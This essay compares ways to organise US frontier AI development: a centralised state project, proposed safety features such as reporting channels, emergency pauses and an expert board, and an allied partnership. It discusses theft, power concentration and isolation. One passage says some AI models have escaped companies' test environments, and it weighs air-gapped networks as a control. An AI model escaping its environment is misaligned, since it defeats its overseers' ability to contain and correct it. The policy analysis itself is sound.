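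A more practical argument for a single project is that it could better prevent theft. Several companies, each with its own security staff and weak points, now hold models that a rival state would like to steal. A single project would have fewer sites to guard and could use the government's counterintelligence services. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to keep their model weights from determined states without government help. But the government can help protect the models without owning the companies. A merger would also put every company's methods in one place, so a single successful spy could take all of them.

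I think the strongest argument for putting all the American developers in one organisation is that it would be easier to slow down. A company that pauses to fix a dangerous model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A single organisation could use a six-month lead to work on safety without worrying about a domestic rival, though it would still face pressure to beat China.

### Safety features for a state project

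Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance, then proposed seven features to make a centralised government AGI project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development.

The most developed proposal concerns how bad news reaches the top. Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals (perhaps quarterly), whenever they increased effective compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list agreed beforehand. For emergencies, she suggests something like CRITIC, a system that US intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with their managers could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case through a formal channel, and whistleblowers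 would be protected.

The project would also need a way to stop. Either leaders or technical staff could call an emergency pause, and developers would have to make the case that the next stage was safe before starting it. Congress would pass a law giving a board of technical experts the authority to approve or block important decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more access to computer systems. Internal auditors would check how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

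The project would also have one group to track rival countries and plan responses to theft, military threats and an attempted power grab from within. Another would develop ways to verify an international agreement, including controls built into chips. The board would limit what AI systems doing AI research could do, and supervision would increase as they sped up the work.

These are sensible measures. The board matters most, because it could tell the president no, but it is also the hardest to achieve. Trump has dismissed members of several independent agencies, and a board doesn't bind anyone if the president can replace its members after a vote he dislikes. A project with this safeguard also could not be secret in the way Groves's was, because Congress can hardly create a board for a project that most of its members don't know about.

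### The danger of concentrated power

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, objects to political control of technology in general, and recent use of the Defense Production Act gives some support to that worry. Grabow (2026) writes in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the act has become a general tool of presidential intervention under both parties. A Roll Call headline, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), describes one way politics can shape who gets the money. Officials who handed out scarce AI chips would also be tempted to let politics influence their decisions, with much more at stake.

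Capable AI could also weaken an old check on rulers, their need for other people's cooperation. A president who wants to spy on opponents needs analysts to read their messages, and some analysts may refuse or talk to a reporter. An AI system doing that work might not refuse, particularly if the president controlled its training. The Pentagon's demand in February met resistance because a private company owned Claude, and a state monopoly would leave no outside supplier to object.

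Under private ownership, a company's chief executive could also misuse a very capable model. But several companies compete, and the government can investigate them. It is much harder to see who would investigate a project that combined the best AI with the powers of the presidency.

### What isolation would require

Wartime Los Alamos was remote and fenced, its mail was censored, and its scientists couldn't tell their relatives what they were doing. Similar secrecy for AI developers would mean background checks, limits on travel and contacts, and an end to publishing. Many of the best researchers at American companies come from abroad, including from China, and security clearances normally require US citizenship, so some would be excluded. Others would leave for jobs with higher pay and fewer rules.

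Isolation would also cause delays. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will become eight times as large in that time. Officials could rush the checks, but that would make it easier for a spy to get in. A closed project would also have no customers, so the government would have to replace the revenue and investment that now pay for the chips.

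AI companies have a security problem. RAND sorts AI security into five levels, from SL1 to SL5, the level needed to stop the most capable states. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that no company in 2024 met even SL3, the level at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

Isolating AI companies' systems from outside networks would prevent some thefts more reliably than others. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its research from staff discussions, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models. A closed network would probably have stopped that. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI technology while secretly working with Chinese companies. Isolation is less effective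 against insiders with authorized access, such as Klaus Fuchs, who passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. It would also stop Chinese developers from extracting capabilities from American models, but everyone else outside would lose access to the models too.

An AI model may itself escape, as some did from companies' test environments, a problem Groves never faced. A network with no outside connection addresses this risk, which guards and clearances do not. A company can build such a network without moving its staff to a remote site like Los Alamos.

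More limited secrecy therefore looks better than a new Los Alamos. The government could help companies protect the weights, the most valuable training methods and the machines that test dangerous models, and vet the fairly small number of people who need access to them. Most other staff could live and work normally. Even this would slow research somewhat, because people with access couldn't talk freely to those without it.

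### An allied project instead

Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and the companies form a partnership to carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. He argues that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project controlled by one state or one technology company. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

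The partnership is one of four institutions in Belfield's plan. The others are national rules for frontier AI, an international agency to check that countries apply them, and an agreement that only countries with approved rules may import the most advanced chips. Countries would join to get access to these chips. Belfield thinks this could work because so few firms make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each kind of nuclear equipment under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

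In his account, frontier training would soon cost more than almost any company could pay. Companies have since raised far more than seemed likely in 2024, so they need partner governments' money less than he expected. His plan also avoids only some of the obstacles that make an ordinary national project look unlikely. The government would have to compensate owners, get new powers from Congress and find staff who can run a frontier laboratory, when it has struggled to keep a director at CAISI. Allies could share the cost and supply some of the staff, but the government would still need legal authority under American law.

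Including allies would make it harder for an American president to misuse the project, because several other governments could see into it. It would also give more people access to the project's secrets, and some might be spies, as Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British mission, was for the Soviet Union. Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain after the war through the Atomic Energy Act, so a partner might reasonably ask what would happen to its share once the project succeeded. Belfield accepts that his institutions could take years or decades to build, and says that his scenarios would be much less compelling if better methods reduced the need for huge concentrations of chips.

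### Who could find out, and who could say no

The arrangements differ most in what outsiders can learn and do. The last column of the table describes a company under a binding federal safety law. The United States does not yet have such a law, and its testing of frontier models is currently voluntary.

| Source of oversight | Secret state programme | National laboratory | Regulated company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
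| Congress | A few informed members and a classified budget | Yearly budget votes, reports and outside reviews | Hearings, subpoenas and whatever reports the law requires |
| Courts | Few people know enough to sue, and the government can withhold evidence as a state secret | Ordinary contract and employment cases, but limited access to classified work | The company can challenge the government, and injured people can sue the company |
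| Staff who object | Classified channels, if the project creates them | Whistleblower laws, with limits on classified matters | Whistleblower laws, or a job with a competitor |
| Power to stop the work | The president and the project's director | The sponsor, or Congress through the budget | Managers, or a regulator if the law allows it |

A regulated company can still hide a lot, and a regulator may come to depend on it for expertise. But when the company is separate from the government, the public can hear their disagreements. People know what the Pentagon asked Anthropic for, and what Hegseth threatened, because Anthropic could refuse, go to court and get the officials' emails into a public record. If the government had owned Claude, the disagreement about surveillance would have been between an official and a subordinate, and probably classified.
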